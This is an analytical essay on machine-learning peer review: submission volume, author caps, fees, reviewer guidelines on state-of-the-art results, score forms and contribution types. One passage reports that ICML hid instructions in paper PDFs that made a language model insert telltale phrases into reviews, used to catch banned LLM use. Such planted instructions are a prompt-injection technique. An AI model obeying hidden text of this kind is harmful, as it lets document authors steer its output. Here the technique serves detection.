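Luck tends to even out over a long list of papers, so the number of acceptances is close to the number of submissions multiplied by the average chance of acceptance. Someone who submits 40 papers with a 25% chance each can expect about ten acceptances, and so can someone who submits 17 with a 60% chance each. A CV lists only the acceptances, so an employer can't tell these two people apart, and a high count is a more accurate measure of persistence than of quality.

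Raffel wants employers to read the papers instead, and has hired students with no first-author publications. Cortes and Lawrence likewise advise putting less weight on papers at leading conferences. But a committee with hundreds of applicants does not have time to read all their papers. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* says one purpose of peer review is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure and grant money, since a paper's true impact may take years to appear. A compromise is to ask applicants for their two or three best papers and ignore the rest. The student's fourth quick paper would then help little unless it turned out to be one of the best.

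### When governments changed the reward

If rewards drive volume, changing them should change what researchers write. The best-known case is Australia, which began distributing university funding partly by publication count. *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) reported that the country's share of papers in a major citation index rose by 25% in a decade, while its citation impact fell relative to other countries. Butler blamed funding by volume with little attention to quality.

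In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) repeated the analysis with data covering a longer period. They agreed that output grew, but found that its quality improved too. The Australian case is therefore good evidence that universities produce more of what a formula counts, but not that the extra papers are worse.

Cash bonuses had a clearer drawback. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) compared countries' submissions to *Science* before and after the countries introduced rewards for publishing. Where researchers were paid cash for a paper, submissions rose but the acceptance rate fell, which meant that much of the effect was extra work for editors. A bonus makes even a paper that is unlikely to be accepted worth submitting, because the author has almost nothing to lose. Rewards tied to careers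 had better results.

Chinese universities paid some of the largest bonuses, from $30 to $165,000 per paper, according to Quan, Chen and Shu's *Publish or impoverish* (2017). In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told institutions to stop paying these bonuses, to stop using counts of indexed journal papers as a direct basis for hiring and promotion, and to judge a few representative works instead. The country's output of indexed papers kept growing, but this doesn't prove the reform failed, because output might have grown faster without it and the pandemic began at the same time. Employers who want a quick number can also use official venue rankings, which still grade conferences such as NeurIPS.

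### New ideas in a crowded field

A larger literature could make it harder for new ideas to gain attention, even if every extra paper were sound. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000. When fields published more, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers seldom climbed it gradually.

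Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers stop weighing each new paper on its own and instead relate it to the few works they all know. This gives authors a reason to present their work as an improvement on a familiar method. Field size may not be the whole cause, because large fields differ from small ones in other ways, and search engines that favour well-cited papers arrived while many fields were growing. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that publishing more papers is enough to help new ideas. If a conference accepted every bold submission, each one would get less attention.

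### Papers that cost less to write

If a quick paper takes two weeks instead of three months, the student can write twenty or more a year instead of four. Each then needs only a 3% chance of acceptance for the quick papers together to beat the one careful paper. In the model fitted to the NeurIPS experiments, even papers from the bottom half have a 5% chance. Faster writing could therefore make weak papers worth submitting, and reviewers would have to read them even though they would reject most.

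Language models have reduced the work needed to produce a paper. Contaldi (2026), a physicist, had an AI agent collect the data, run the analysis and draft *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* in under four hours. He estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. The paper is about arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post preprints. ArXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier.

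Most of the growth in computer science came before AI agents. From 2022 to late 2025, computer-science papers on arXiv grew by 24% a year, while papers in other fields grew by 8%, close to their historical rate. Growth in the other fields then sped up. Mathematics submissions more than doubled between September 2025 and September 2026, from 3,945 to 8,203. Two-thirds of that growth came from more authors, and only 18% from more papers per author. The preprint category for AI stayed on its already steep trend. Contaldi attributes the speedup to AI agents because of its timing and because it was largest in fields where people can do the research at a desk. However, it's impossible to tell from submission counts which papers an agent helped write.

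Evidence about individuals is weaker. Contaldi cites a study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that scientists who adopted language models posted 24% to 89% more preprints. Critics point out that the study dated each scientist's adoption from their first abstract that looked machine-written. A scientist is more likely to have an abstract flagged in a month with many papers, so this method can show an increase where there was none.

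AI laboratories have also begun to produce papers in bulk. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and the next day it withdrew three over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Many distinguished researchers publish fewer than 722 papers in a career. But the manuscripts contain real results, so a large number of papers does not by itself indicate poor work. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, which spares reviewers much of the verification. Machine-learning experiments have no equivalent check, and somebody still has to decide which of the results matter.

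### Limits on each author

Conferences have mostly responded by limiting how many papers a person may submit. For 2027, ICLR limits each person to 20. Reviewers must have published at one of about two dozen listed conferences and journals, and each person may submit only one paper that has no author who meets this requirement. If authors exceed a limit, ICLR rejects papers at random until everyone is within it.

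The cap of 20 affects hardly anyone. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors exceeded it in 2026, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. ICLR admits a lower cap would be defensible, but it was wary of hurting junior members of large groups. The one-paper rule matters more. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those had authors with several such papers, so the rule would have blocked fewer than 8% of that year's submissions.

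Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this rule and two stricter limits.

| Limit | Papers blocked | Blocked papers led by the newest authors | Best 3% of papers that get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 91% |
| ICLR's one-paper rule | 3.6% | 76% | 89% |
| No paper without a previously accepted author | 10% | 68% | 84% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24% | 29% | 89% |

The newest authors make up 29% of everyone in the model, so the two rules based on past acceptance mostly affect them. Reviewing hours fall roughly in proportion to the number of papers blocked. Only the two-paper limit saves much work, and it relies on authors knowing which of their papers are best.

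The simulation is probably too harsh on ICLR's rule, because it assumes that newcomers write papers as good as anyone else's. In 2026, ICLR rejected without review a quarter of the papers that had no author qualified to review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. Reviewers may have misjudged some of these papers, but noise probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Arbuzov and colleagues also have a stake in the comparison, because they recommend a system of their own.

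The rule hurts, among others, established researchers from fields whose journals are not on the list and newcomers with several good papers left over from unlucky rejections. They can get around it by adding a qualified co-author who did none of the work. ICLR acknowledges this danger and asks people to report such offers. Counting papers makes this arrangement attractive to both sides, because the added author gains a publication.

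Caps may also shorten author lists without reducing the number of papers. Zhong (2026), in *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?*, notes that the busiest author at ICLR 2025 appeared on 42 submissions, but the busiest first author on only seven. A senior researcher over the limit could take their name off a few papers, and their students would submit them anyway. Zhong has no direct evidence that this happens. If authors don't adjust in time, the computer-vision conference CVPR and several others reject papers outright once an author is over the limit. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025) objects that a rejection tends to hurt early-career researchers more. A professor with 26 papers would lose one, but that paper may be a student's only submission that year.

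So far there is no sign that limits reduce the total number of papers. ICLR 2027 had 40,458 papers with ratings by early November, up from 18,791 a year earlier, though the increase might have been larger without the limits.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv introduced a much tighter limit of two submissions per person per month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. It applies only to the person who uploads the paper, so large groups can take turns uploading, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Contaldi calculates that the limit could have affected at most 23.5% of the mathematics papers from September. He saw no drop in submissions in its first three weeks, and by 23 October arXiv had received 14% more papers than in the whole of October 2025.

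In *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the limit because it ties the amount of science that can appear to the time volunteer moderators have. Someone who does good work quickly with AI has to wait along with someone who posts rubbish. Under another arXiv rule, aimed directly at carelessness, authors face a one-year ban if their submission contains made-up references or other clear proof that nobody checked a language model's output, 404 Media reported.

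### Charging for a submission

A fee lets authors submit as many papers as they like but makes them consider whether each one is worth paying for. For 2026, the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI set a fee of 100 dollars per paper and exempted papers whose authors had no other submission there. The exemption spares most newcomers, the group that ICLR's one-paper rule hurts the most. No one seems to have measured yet how many papers the fee deterred.

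A submission fee probably deters few authors with funding. If every attempt cost 100 dollars, the student's four quick papers would cost about 1,090 dollars and the careful paper about 160. The difference is small next to a year's salary, and a laboratory would usually pay it. An author without a grant, or in a country with low wages, might not be able to submit at all. A fee high enough to change a rich laboratory's plans would exclude many authors with less money.

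Conferences can also require work instead of money, which doesn't favour the rich as much. Anyone who submits four or more papers to ICML in 2026 must serve as a reviewer or in another role, and can lose all of those papers for neglecting the job. ICLR requires six reviews from anyone on three or more papers. But the requirement is the same for three papers as for twenty, so submitting more than three doesn't add any reviewing. Zhong adds that people forced to review will do the minimum. He would rather let researchers earn points for good reviews and exchange them for privileges such as skipping a turn at reviewing.

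Under the system that Arbuzov and colleagues recommend, one author of each submission would help to rank short summaries of other papers and review some of the finalists in full, which would take about 3.4 hours of reading per submission. This would supply enough reviewing for a large number of papers, but would hardly deter people from submitting so many. The student's eleven submissions would require 37 hours of reading, less than a week's work, in return for almost three acceptances.

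## Telling reviewers not to require the best score

The easiest way for a conference to try to change what reviewers demand is to tell them that a paper doesn't need the best score. Computer-vision and NLP conferences have done this since at least 2018. Authors still complain about reviewers who dismiss papers that don't get the best score, which suggests that the advice has a limited effect. Nobody has compared reviewers who received the advice with reviewers who didn't.

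### From one sentence to a list of 17

The *Reviewer Guidelines* for the 2018 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) state that failing to exceed the state of the art on an existing benchmark "is not grounds for rejection by itself". The organisers asked reviewers to weigh novelty and potential impact alongside performance, and to welcome brave ideas even if the authors had not tested them on many datasets. Reviewers also could not reject a paper for scoring below results posted only on arXiv.

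The words "by itself" leave reviewers a lot of freedom. Suppose a reviewer rejects the 79% bird recogniser because its score is low and because it was compared with too few earlier methods. The reviewer has obeyed the rule, even if the low score was the deciding reason.

The chairs of EMNLP went further two years later, because some reviewers at earlier NLP conferences had given low scores to any system that fell short of the record. Their *Advice on Reviewing for EMNLP* (2020) lists eight common shortcuts for reviewers to avoid. It suggests asking "state of which art?", since a paper can also improve on earlier work in other ways, such as efficiency or interpretability. The same passage warns against accepting a paper just because its results are better or its mathematics looks sophisticated. ACL 2021's *Reviewing Advice* repeats this passage.

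The list had 14 entries by 2023 and 17 by May 2026. ACL Rolling Review pairs each shortcut with a reason to reconsider it. In the entry on state-of-the-art results, it tells reviewers that missing the state of the art is not an issue if the authors never claimed to reach it. The student who claims a record at 91.8% therefore still has to prove it, but the 79% recogniser does not need to match that score.

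Under a newer entry, reviewers may ask for a comparison with a company's closed model only if the comparison bears directly on the paper's claims, so they could not insist that the student beat a company's 95%. The chairs of ACL 2023 had recommended a policy on such comparisons after at least one reviewer asked for one with ChatGPT.

### What authors reported at ACL 2023

The most detailed record of such advice in practice comes from ACL 2023, where Rogers and colleagues ran the program. They asked even experienced reviewers to read the list of shortcuts, and gave authors a way to report faulty reviews. They were assessing their own reforms, but they published enough figures for readers to check many of their conclusions.

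Authors reported problems with 12.9% of the 12,606 reviews, sometimes several in one review.

| Problem reported | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts such as "not novel", "too simple" or "not SOTA" | 5.4% |
| No sign of expertise | 4.3% |
| Scores that do not match the text | 3.6% |
| Not specific enough | 2.2% |
| Rude or unprofessional | 1.7% |
| Missing or too short | 1.6% |
| Unsuited to the type of contribution | 1.2% |
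| Unsuited to the type of paper | 0.8% |

Three years after EMNLP's list, shortcuts were still the most common complaint. The first row combines several of them, so it doesn't show how many reviewers demanded state-of-the-art results. Authors also complain mainly about unfavorable reviews, and 95% of the reviews they reported gave a score of 3 or less out of 5 for at least one quality. Area chairs' comments suggest that many of the complaints were not fully justified. We also don't know what share of complaints would have been about shortcuts without the list, so we can't tell whether it helped.

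The complaints were spread across 1,311 reviewers, 1,060 of whom received only one. Experienced reviewers attracted as many complaints as new ones, judging by the experience they reported in their profiles. Advice therefore has to reach nearly all reviewers.

Most reviewers who answered a survey found the training material clear, but 13.4% said they would probably never spend time on reviewer training in any format. The true share is likely higher, because only 11.4% of reviewers answered and people who skip training probably skip surveys too.

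Short papers provide something closer to a test of whether the wording of instructions affects reviews. Rogers and colleagues told reviewers that short papers had been at a disadvantage, defined soundness separately for them and asked senior area chairs to give them their own quota. The main conference still accepted 16.5% of short papers and 23.5% of long ones, mostly because reviewers gave the short ones lower scores. That 7-point gap is nearly as large as the 7.9-point gap at EMNLP in 2020. These were different conferences, and short papers may be weaker on average, but if the new instructions had a large effect, it should have been visible.

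Rogers and colleagues still think that published rules spread over time, through authors more than reviewers. An author with a bad review has a strong incentive to read the guidelines and quote them in a complaint, and the area chair then has to read them to handle it. This is plausible, but it would take years and wouldn't reduce careless praise, since few authors report a reviewer for overvaluing their record score.

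### Separate scores for soundness and excitement

Rogers and colleagues also changed the review form. Earlier ACL conferences had asked for one overall recommendation, but the new form had separate scores for soundness, with five levels, and excitement, with nine, both running from 1 to 5. Rogers and colleagues hoped to publish every sound paper at least in *Findings*, a companion to the main proceedings, and to reserve the main conference for the most exciting work. A reviewer unexcited by the 79% recogniser could give it a low excitement score, but would need to point to a fault to justify a low soundness score. Authors could then use their reply to argue about faults rather than the reviewer's taste.

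The table shows how the soundness and excitement scores were related to decisions. "Sound" means a soundness score of at least 3, and "exciting" means an excitement score of at least 3.5.

| Opinion of the three reviewers | Main conference | *Findings* | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All found the paper sound | 88% | 65% | 22% |
| At most one found it sound | 1% | 5% | 40% |
| All found it exciting | 48% | 11% | 3% |
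| At most one found it exciting | 12% | 49% | 84% |

A paper could get into the main conference when a reviewer found it unexciting, but rarely when one found it unsound. Soundness was not enough for acceptance, though, as 22% of rejected papers were sound according to all three of their reviewers. Rogers and colleagues attribute these rejections mostly to quotas. About 60% of submissions had at least two reviewers who found them sound and one who found them exciting, and senior area chairs often rejected papers that area chairs had recommended, solely to stay within their quotas.

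When places are limited, the excitement score can bring back the preference for top scores that the advice was meant to remove. A reviewer who would once have rejected a paper for not achieving the best score can now call it unexciting without having to give a reason.

Rogers and colleagues also estimated the effect of each score with the chairs' recommendations held constant. One more point of average soundness roughly doubled a paper's odds of being accepted rather than rejected, both for the main conference and for *Findings*. One more point of excitement multiplied the odds by 1.84 for *Findings* but by only 1.03 for the main conference, which surprised them because excitement was meant to matter most there. This is weak evidence that excitement mattered less than intended, because the chairs' recommendations already took it into account, and the two scores were strongly correlated (0.68),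 which makes their effects hard to separate. The 1.03 is also so imprecise that the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.3.

They had hoped that the more specific soundness question would make reviewers agree more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, reviewers reached 0.32 for soundness and 0.31 for excitement. Agreement on a single overall score had been 0.32 at EMNLP 2022 and 0.35 at another NLP conference in 2023.

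Rogers and colleagues nevertheless call the change a success, partly because all three reviewers agreed on soundness for 77% of accepted papers, but on excitement for only 37%. But most accepted papers got positive soundness scores from all their reviewers, so reviewers would often have agreed by chance. After correction for chance, agreement on accepted papers was 0.03 for soundness and 0.09 for excitement. More than 80% of the authors, reviewers and chairs who answered the surveys supported the change or did not object to it. Since February 2025, ACL Rolling Review has asked for an overall recommendation as well as soundness and excitement scores.

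### Which kinds of paper got in

ACL 2023 asked authors what kinds of contribution their papers made and let them choose more than one. If reviewers still judged every paper by its results, papers that offered something other than a better method should have done badly. The table covers the papers that went through full review, and the conference accepted 46.9% of these for the main proceedings or *Findings*.

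| Kind of contribution | Share of submissions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of earlier work | 2.1% | 66% |
| Theory | 3.8% | 57% |
| Software and trained models | 12.1% | 57% |
| Position papers | 2.6% | 54% |
| Interpretability and model analysis | 25.3% | 52% |
| Efficiency | 9.6% | 50% |
| Methods for languages or tasks with little data | 18.2% | 50% |
| Data resources | 19.0% | 49% |
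| Data analysis | 10.5% | 48% |
| Engineering experiments | 61.5% | 47% |
| Surveys | 1.6% | 44% |

Engineering experiments, which include most papers that try to improve on the state of the art, did no better than average. Reproductions did best, even though a preference for either novelty or record scores should hurt them. There were only about 80 reproductions, so their true rate could easily be ten points lower.

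These figures are reassuring about reproductions and efficiency papers, but the advice may not be the cause. Rogers and colleagues had also matched papers with reviewers who said they wanted to review that kind of work, in about 85% of reviews. People who attempt a reproduction may also be unusually careful. The table can't show how reviewers treated new methods with mediocre scores, which the advice was most obviously meant to protect, because nobody recorded which engineering papers achieved the best score.

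### Whether reviewers obey

The best evidence on how many reviewers follow an instruction they dislike comes from a rule on a different subject, the use of language models. In 2026, ICML put every reviewer of ordinary research papers under one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied the results in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, using an experiment and an anonymous survey.

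Of 732 survey respondents under the ban, 165 (22.5%) reported breaking it. Of 425 under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that it prohibited. Common reasons were too many papers, too little time and uncertainty about what was allowed.

Other measures of how often reviewers broke the ban give very different rates. ICML hid instructions in the PDF files that made a language model insert two odd phrases into any review it wrote. This caught about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, and ICML rejected 497 papers by reviewers it had caught. A program that detects machine-written text classified only 48% of a sample of reviews, by randomly chosen reviewers who were banned from using language models, as written by a person. The hidden instructions missed anyone who avoided pasting the phrases, and the detector makes mistakes, so the true rate is unknown.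 The survey is also imperfect, because people volunteered for it and ICML had excluded the reviewers it caught.

The ban changed some reviewers' behavior, even though many others broke it. Among reviewers randomly assigned to the permissive policy, the detector classified 35% of reviews as human-written, 13 points fewer than under the ban.

This is only an indirect guide to whether reviewers would obey rules about criteria. People know whether they have opened a chatbot, but a reviewer may mark a paper down for its score without noticing, or believe the reason was some other weakness. ICML could also set a trap for chatbot users and reject their papers, but nobody can tell from a review what the reviewer's motive was. So reviewers might obey a rule about criteria less often than the ban. On the other hand, breaking the ban saved hours of work, and a conscientious reviewer would find it easier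 to ignore a paper's rank than to give up a useful tool. We therefore can't use 22.5% to estimate how many reviewers would ignore advice about records.

The permissive policy is perhaps the closer comparison, because reviewers under it also had to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of doing the same thing. Reviewers told not to require the best score may similarly consider performance, but must not base their recommendation on it alone.

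Reviewers may not remember a rule even after being told it repeatedly. ICML displayed each reviewer's policy on every paper they had to review, but two months later 9.7% of surveyed reviewers said they were unsure which policy had applied to them, though some may have been reluctant to say.

The policies made almost no difference to acceptance rates or average scores. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it randomly moved from the permissive policy to the ban, and 26.5% of those it left under the permissive policy. Neither policy told reviewers what to value in a paper, so this result doesn't suggest that telling them not to require the best score would do equally little harm or good.

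A conference could test the advice in a similar experiment by showing it to a random half of its reviewers and comparing the two halves' scores for papers that fall short of the best published results. The ACL Rolling Review Data Collection, which gathers reviews for research, has added authors' complaints, and review scores from before and after authors' replies, to the data it plans to release. These additions will help measure how common the shortcuts are, but they will not replace a randomized experiment.

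### Reminders while the reviewer is writing

Reviewers who read guidelines do so before they open the paper, but a reminder might work better just after they write a sentence that breaks one. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes an optional program that checks the weaknesses listed in a draft review against ten of the 17 shortcuts, including requiring the best score. The program does not suggest content or affect decisions.

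An earlier version of the program, which checked for more general faults such as vagueness, flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. Reviewers then revised their text and the reviews improved, but only according to the program's own measure. ACL Rolling Review plans to check whether authors complain less. Because the program is optional, careful reviewers may use it most.

Another approach is to tell reviewers what to check. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn past reviews into a checklist of points that reviewers can verify from the submission itself. In a study with 20 people, the checklist reduced the error in their ranking of papers from 0.48 to 0.22, measured against the order from NeurIPS 2021.

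The checklist has a serious limitation for this purpose, because Liu and colleagues define the correct score as the average that all eligible reviewers would give without help. If most of those reviewers overrate state-of-the-art results, a score that matches their average still counts as accurate. A checklist can therefore make a paper's score depend less on which reviewers it gets while preserving a bias that most of them share.

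### What an area chair can do

An area chair can act on a bad reason after a reviewer has given it. In ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, "results are not sota" is one of the faults that area chairs should look for as reviews arrive. They can respond in several ways:

- **Ask for a correction.** The area chair writes to the reviewer and names the fault, which works best with junior reviewers who are willing to improve.
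- **Discount the reason.** Authors can report a faulty review, and the area chair must then state whether the complaint is justified and take it into account if so.
- **Overrule the scores.** Area chairs are there as experts and do not have to average the reviewers' scores. They may read the paper themselves and side with one reviewer against the others.
- **Get a new review.** The area chair can bring in an emergency reviewer, who has about a day to write.
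- **Throw the review out.** In the worst cases the area chair tells the authors and the other chairs that the review falls below the required standard and will not count.

Suppose two reviewers recommend rejecting the 79% recogniser because it scores below the baseline, and a third explains why the principle is promising. Once the reviewers have submitted their scores, the guidelines can't change the average. But an area chair can set the two complaints aside and recommend the paper if it has no other flaws.

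Journal editors have similar powers and usually more time, since they can wait weeks for another opinion. This may help explain why the editors that Teplitskiy and colleagues studied did more for novel papers than their reviewers.

Area chairs can find many faulty reasons in reviews. Liu and colleagues broke NeurIPS 2021 reviews into separate claims and had a language model check the concrete criticisms against the papers. The papers clearly refuted 18.2% of the criticisms that could be judged from their text. The model read the published versions, so some authors may have fixed the problem after the review. Area chairs also can't wait for a second reviewer to confirm a criticism, because 81% of the issues appeared in only one review.

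In practice, area chairs also use shortcuts. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), a study of how they work, found that 18 area chairs relied on long, detailed reviews that gave concrete evidence and whose writers took part in the discussion. Evidence is a good reason to trust a review, but length is not. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people rated reviews more highly after researchers had lengthened them without adding anything useful. A reviewer who complains at length that a paper lacks a state-of-the-art result may therefore carry more weight than one who praises its idea in a paragraph.

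Area chairs depend on reviewers for help, too. At ACL 2023 they started discussions about 2,901 papers, and no reviewer replied in about 27% of them. In one case, a strong paper lost its place when an expert reviewer who admired it could have persuaded the area chair but stayed out of the discussion, thinking a positive review was enough. When authors complained about a review, area chairs confirmed dealing with the problem for only about 31% of the papers, though the true share is probably higher because the form they used was clumsy.

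If area chairs have more power, one who strongly prefers record results or fashionable ideas can do more damage than one reviewer among three. Authors normally cannot answer an area chair's own criticisms, so ACL Rolling Review asks area chairs to add new ones only if the reviewers missed something crucial, and to label them.

Xu and colleagues propose that area chairs also record which claims in the reviews decided a borderline case. A senior area chair could then see when a paper's failure to get the best score had decided the case, and a conference could count how often that happened.

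## Judging papers by the kind of contribution they declare

A conference can ask authors what kind of contribution their paper makes and give reviewers a different standard for each kind. This can keep reviewers from relying on bad reasons, whereas an area chair can only set those reasons aside afterwards. At two conferences, authors can now declare that their paper offers a promising idea with only preliminary tests, which is the closest any large conference's main track has come to publishing new ideas regardless of performance.

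### Six kinds of paper at COLING 2018

The International Conference on Computational Linguistics (COLING) tried separate review standards for different types of paper in 2018. Its program chairs, Derczynski and Bender (2021), explain in *Towards better interdisciplinary science* that the usual single review form seemed to make it harder for unconventional papers to be accepted. Borrowing an idea from ACL 2010, they wrote six forms, and authors chose one by declaring their paper's type. They published five draft types on a blog and added a sixth, for surveys, after reading the comments. They turned down a theory type because they feared a longer list would be hard to follow.

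Authors could read the review questions before submitting. One commenter pointed out that authors might shape their papers to fit, and Derczynski and Bender welcomed this, especially for newcomers. Reviewers of engineering experiments rated how clearly the authors stated a hypothesis, and work on a language other than English counted as a kind of novelty. The forms also encouraged authors to analyse why a method succeeds or fails. A method that fell short of state-of-the-art results could therefore earn credit in several ways, although COLING had no paper type for an idea with hardly any tests.

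| Type of paper | Submissions | Average score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering experiment | 657 | 2.86 | 38% |
| Computer-assisted linguistic analysis | 163 | 2.85 | 33% |
| Resource, such as a dataset | 106 | 2.76 | 32% |
| Reproduction | 35 | 2.92 | 49% |
| Position paper | 31 | 2.41 | 32% |
| Survey | 25 | 2.93 | 55% |

The acceptance rates exclude withdrawn papers. Reproductions did well, as they did at ACL 2023, but COLING accepted only 17 of them, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from a third to nearly two-thirds. Position papers had by far the lowest scores but were accepted about as often as resource papers. Withdrawals explain some of this, since the percentages imply that six of the 31 position papers were withdrawn and eight of the remaining 25 were accepted. Derczynski and Bender had also told area chairs not to rank papers by their average score, because they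 considered three reviewers too small a sample.

These figures can't show whether the new forms helped anyone, because nobody reviewed the same papers with an ordinary form. Of 434 authors who answered a survey, 91% called paper types a good idea. Only 128 of more than 1,200 reviewers responded, and 30% of those thought the questions were better than usual, while 57% thought they were about the same.

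COLING also gave each type of paper its own award and named no overall best paper, because Derczynski and Bender believed that when a conference gives only a few awards, they tend to go to the most conventional work.

### Two versions of "Concept & Feasibility"

In 2026 ECCV and NeurIPS both introduced contribution types, including one for early ideas that both call Concept & Feasibility. ECCV's *Guidance to Reviewers on Contribution Types* describes four others: Algorithms/General, Theory/Foundational, Applied/Systems, and Datasets/Benchmarks. For every type except Algorithms/General, it lists typical shortcomings that reviewers are asked not to penalise. For example, reviewers should not mark down an applied system or a dataset for limited methodological novelty. The reform therefore relaxes the demand for novelty as well as the demand for state-of-the-art results.

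The Algorithms/General type also has a list of what a paper may lack, but it covers only a dataset, a deployment and extensive theory, which few people expect from a paper about a method anyway. The list doesn't mention state-of-the-art results. Reviewers ask whether the method substantially advances the state of the art, though advances in efficiency, simplicity or interpretability also count. ECCV describes this type as the traditional way of reviewing and advises authors to choose it when in doubt.

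NeurIPS (2026) hoped its contribution types would help "cultivate the diversity of papers" at the conference. Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret its questions differently for each. The two conferences' rules for Concept & Feasibility papers differ more than the shared name suggests.

| | ECCV 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | Genuinely novel, and able to influence the field if developed further | "Highly novel", with the potential to change how people approach a class of problems |
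| The evidence | Enough to make the core idea credible, such as a toy experiment or a small prototype | Claims "strongly supported", even if the idea is too broad to validate in one paper |
| No record, no large experiments, no exhaustive ablations | Reviewers should not penalise them | The guidance for this type doesn't mention them |
| Changing the label | Reviewers may, if they justify it in writing | Nobody may |

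Neither conference lowers its standard of proof. ECCV's *Guidance to Authors on Contribution Types* says that the category "does not relax rigor", and reviewers check that authors haven't overstated their preliminary results. But ECCV asks for less evidence because the claim is smaller, while NeurIPS asks for strong evidence for a claim that may be very large.

An ECCV reviewer who thinks the authors chose the wrong type must name a better one and explain how the change affected the rating. The authors can dispute this in their reply. ECCV's *Guidance to Area Chairs on Contribution Types* leaves the area chair to decide whether the objection is reasonable. If the committee agrees with the reviewer, it may judge the paper by the rules for the other type. ECCV also lets reviewers state which types they prefer to review. This might steer an early idea towards people who enjoy such papers, but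 expertise in the subject takes priority.

### One architecture under four standards

Suppose a small laboratory invents an architecture, or overall plan for a neural network, that represents a bird explicitly as a set of parts and the distances between them. The laboratory trains the network on 50 photographs of each of ten species. The network identifies 82% of the test photographs correctly, against 74% for an ordinary network trained on the same pictures. The laboratory can't afford to train it on the large public collection.

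If the authors choose Algorithms/General at ECCV, reviewers will ask whether the comparisons are comprehensive and whether the method is likely to work beyond the task tested. They could reasonably answer no to both, because the experiment covers only ten species and one rival method. Under Concept & Feasibility, reviewers should overlook the size of the experiment and ask whether it makes the idea credible. It probably does, provided the authors claim only that the design helps when photographs are scarce. If they claim in the abstract that it can replace today's networks, the paper fails this standard too.

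NeurIPS defines originality broadly in its general standard, so a new architecture should do well on it. But NeurIPS also asks reviewers whether a submission is complete or still in progress, and this one looks unfinished. Choosing Concept & Feasibility partly answers that objection, but reviewers then have to believe that the design could change how people approach recognition, which is harder to show. A lead of eight points on ten species is weak evidence for that. NeurIPS wants the tests in such a paper to indicate its wider significance, so the laboratory might do better to add small experiments on leaves and insects than one large experiment on birds.

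NeurIPS offers the 2017 paper on capsule networks as a model for this type. The paper introduced a new architecture, reported promising results on tasks based on a collection of handwritten digits, and openly left many other tests for later. This is encouraging for the laboratory, but NeurIPS accepted the paper without any special label. The example therefore shows what the organisers have in mind, but gives little evidence about whether the label will get papers accepted that would otherwise have failed. Capsule networks also never became a standard design, so even a celebrated concept paper can have less potential than its reviewers hoped.

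The paper probably has its best chance as a concept paper at ECCV, unless a reviewer persuades the area chair that it is an ordinary method paper with too few experiments.

### An idea, its signature and a tailored experiment

How can a small experiment strongly support a large idea? Diaz-Rodriguez, a researcher at York University in Toronto, offers an answer in the position paper at ICML 2026 that argues for putting ideas at the centre of machine learning. The proposal, called Ideas First, has three steps:

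- **Idea.** The authors make a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does, often worked out in a simplified setting, and state where it should apply and where it may fail.
- **Signature.** They work out what pattern they should see in a realistic model if the idea is right.
- **Tailored experiment.** They build a test to detect that pattern, including a case in which the idea predicts that it will be absent.

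The bird laboratory could do this with little work. Its idea is that knowing how a bird's parts are arranged makes up for having few examples. If that is right, its network's lead should shrink as the number of photographs grows. As a control, the laboratory cuts every picture into squares, shuffles them to destroy the arrangement, and trains both networks again. The results below are invented.

| Photographs per species | Ordinary network | New architecture | Lead | Lead on shuffled pictures |
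|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 68% | 16 points | 1 point |
| 50 | 74% | 82% | 8 points | 0 points |
| 250 | 89% | 90% | 1 point | 0 points |

This is much better evidence for the idea than the single comparison of 82% with 74%, although it uses only 2,500 training photographs. If the lead had remained after the shuffling, the explanation would have been wrong, even with good scores. The table also shows that the advantage may disappear on a large benchmark. That is what we would expect if the idea is right, but a reviewer who looked only for a record would count it against the paper.

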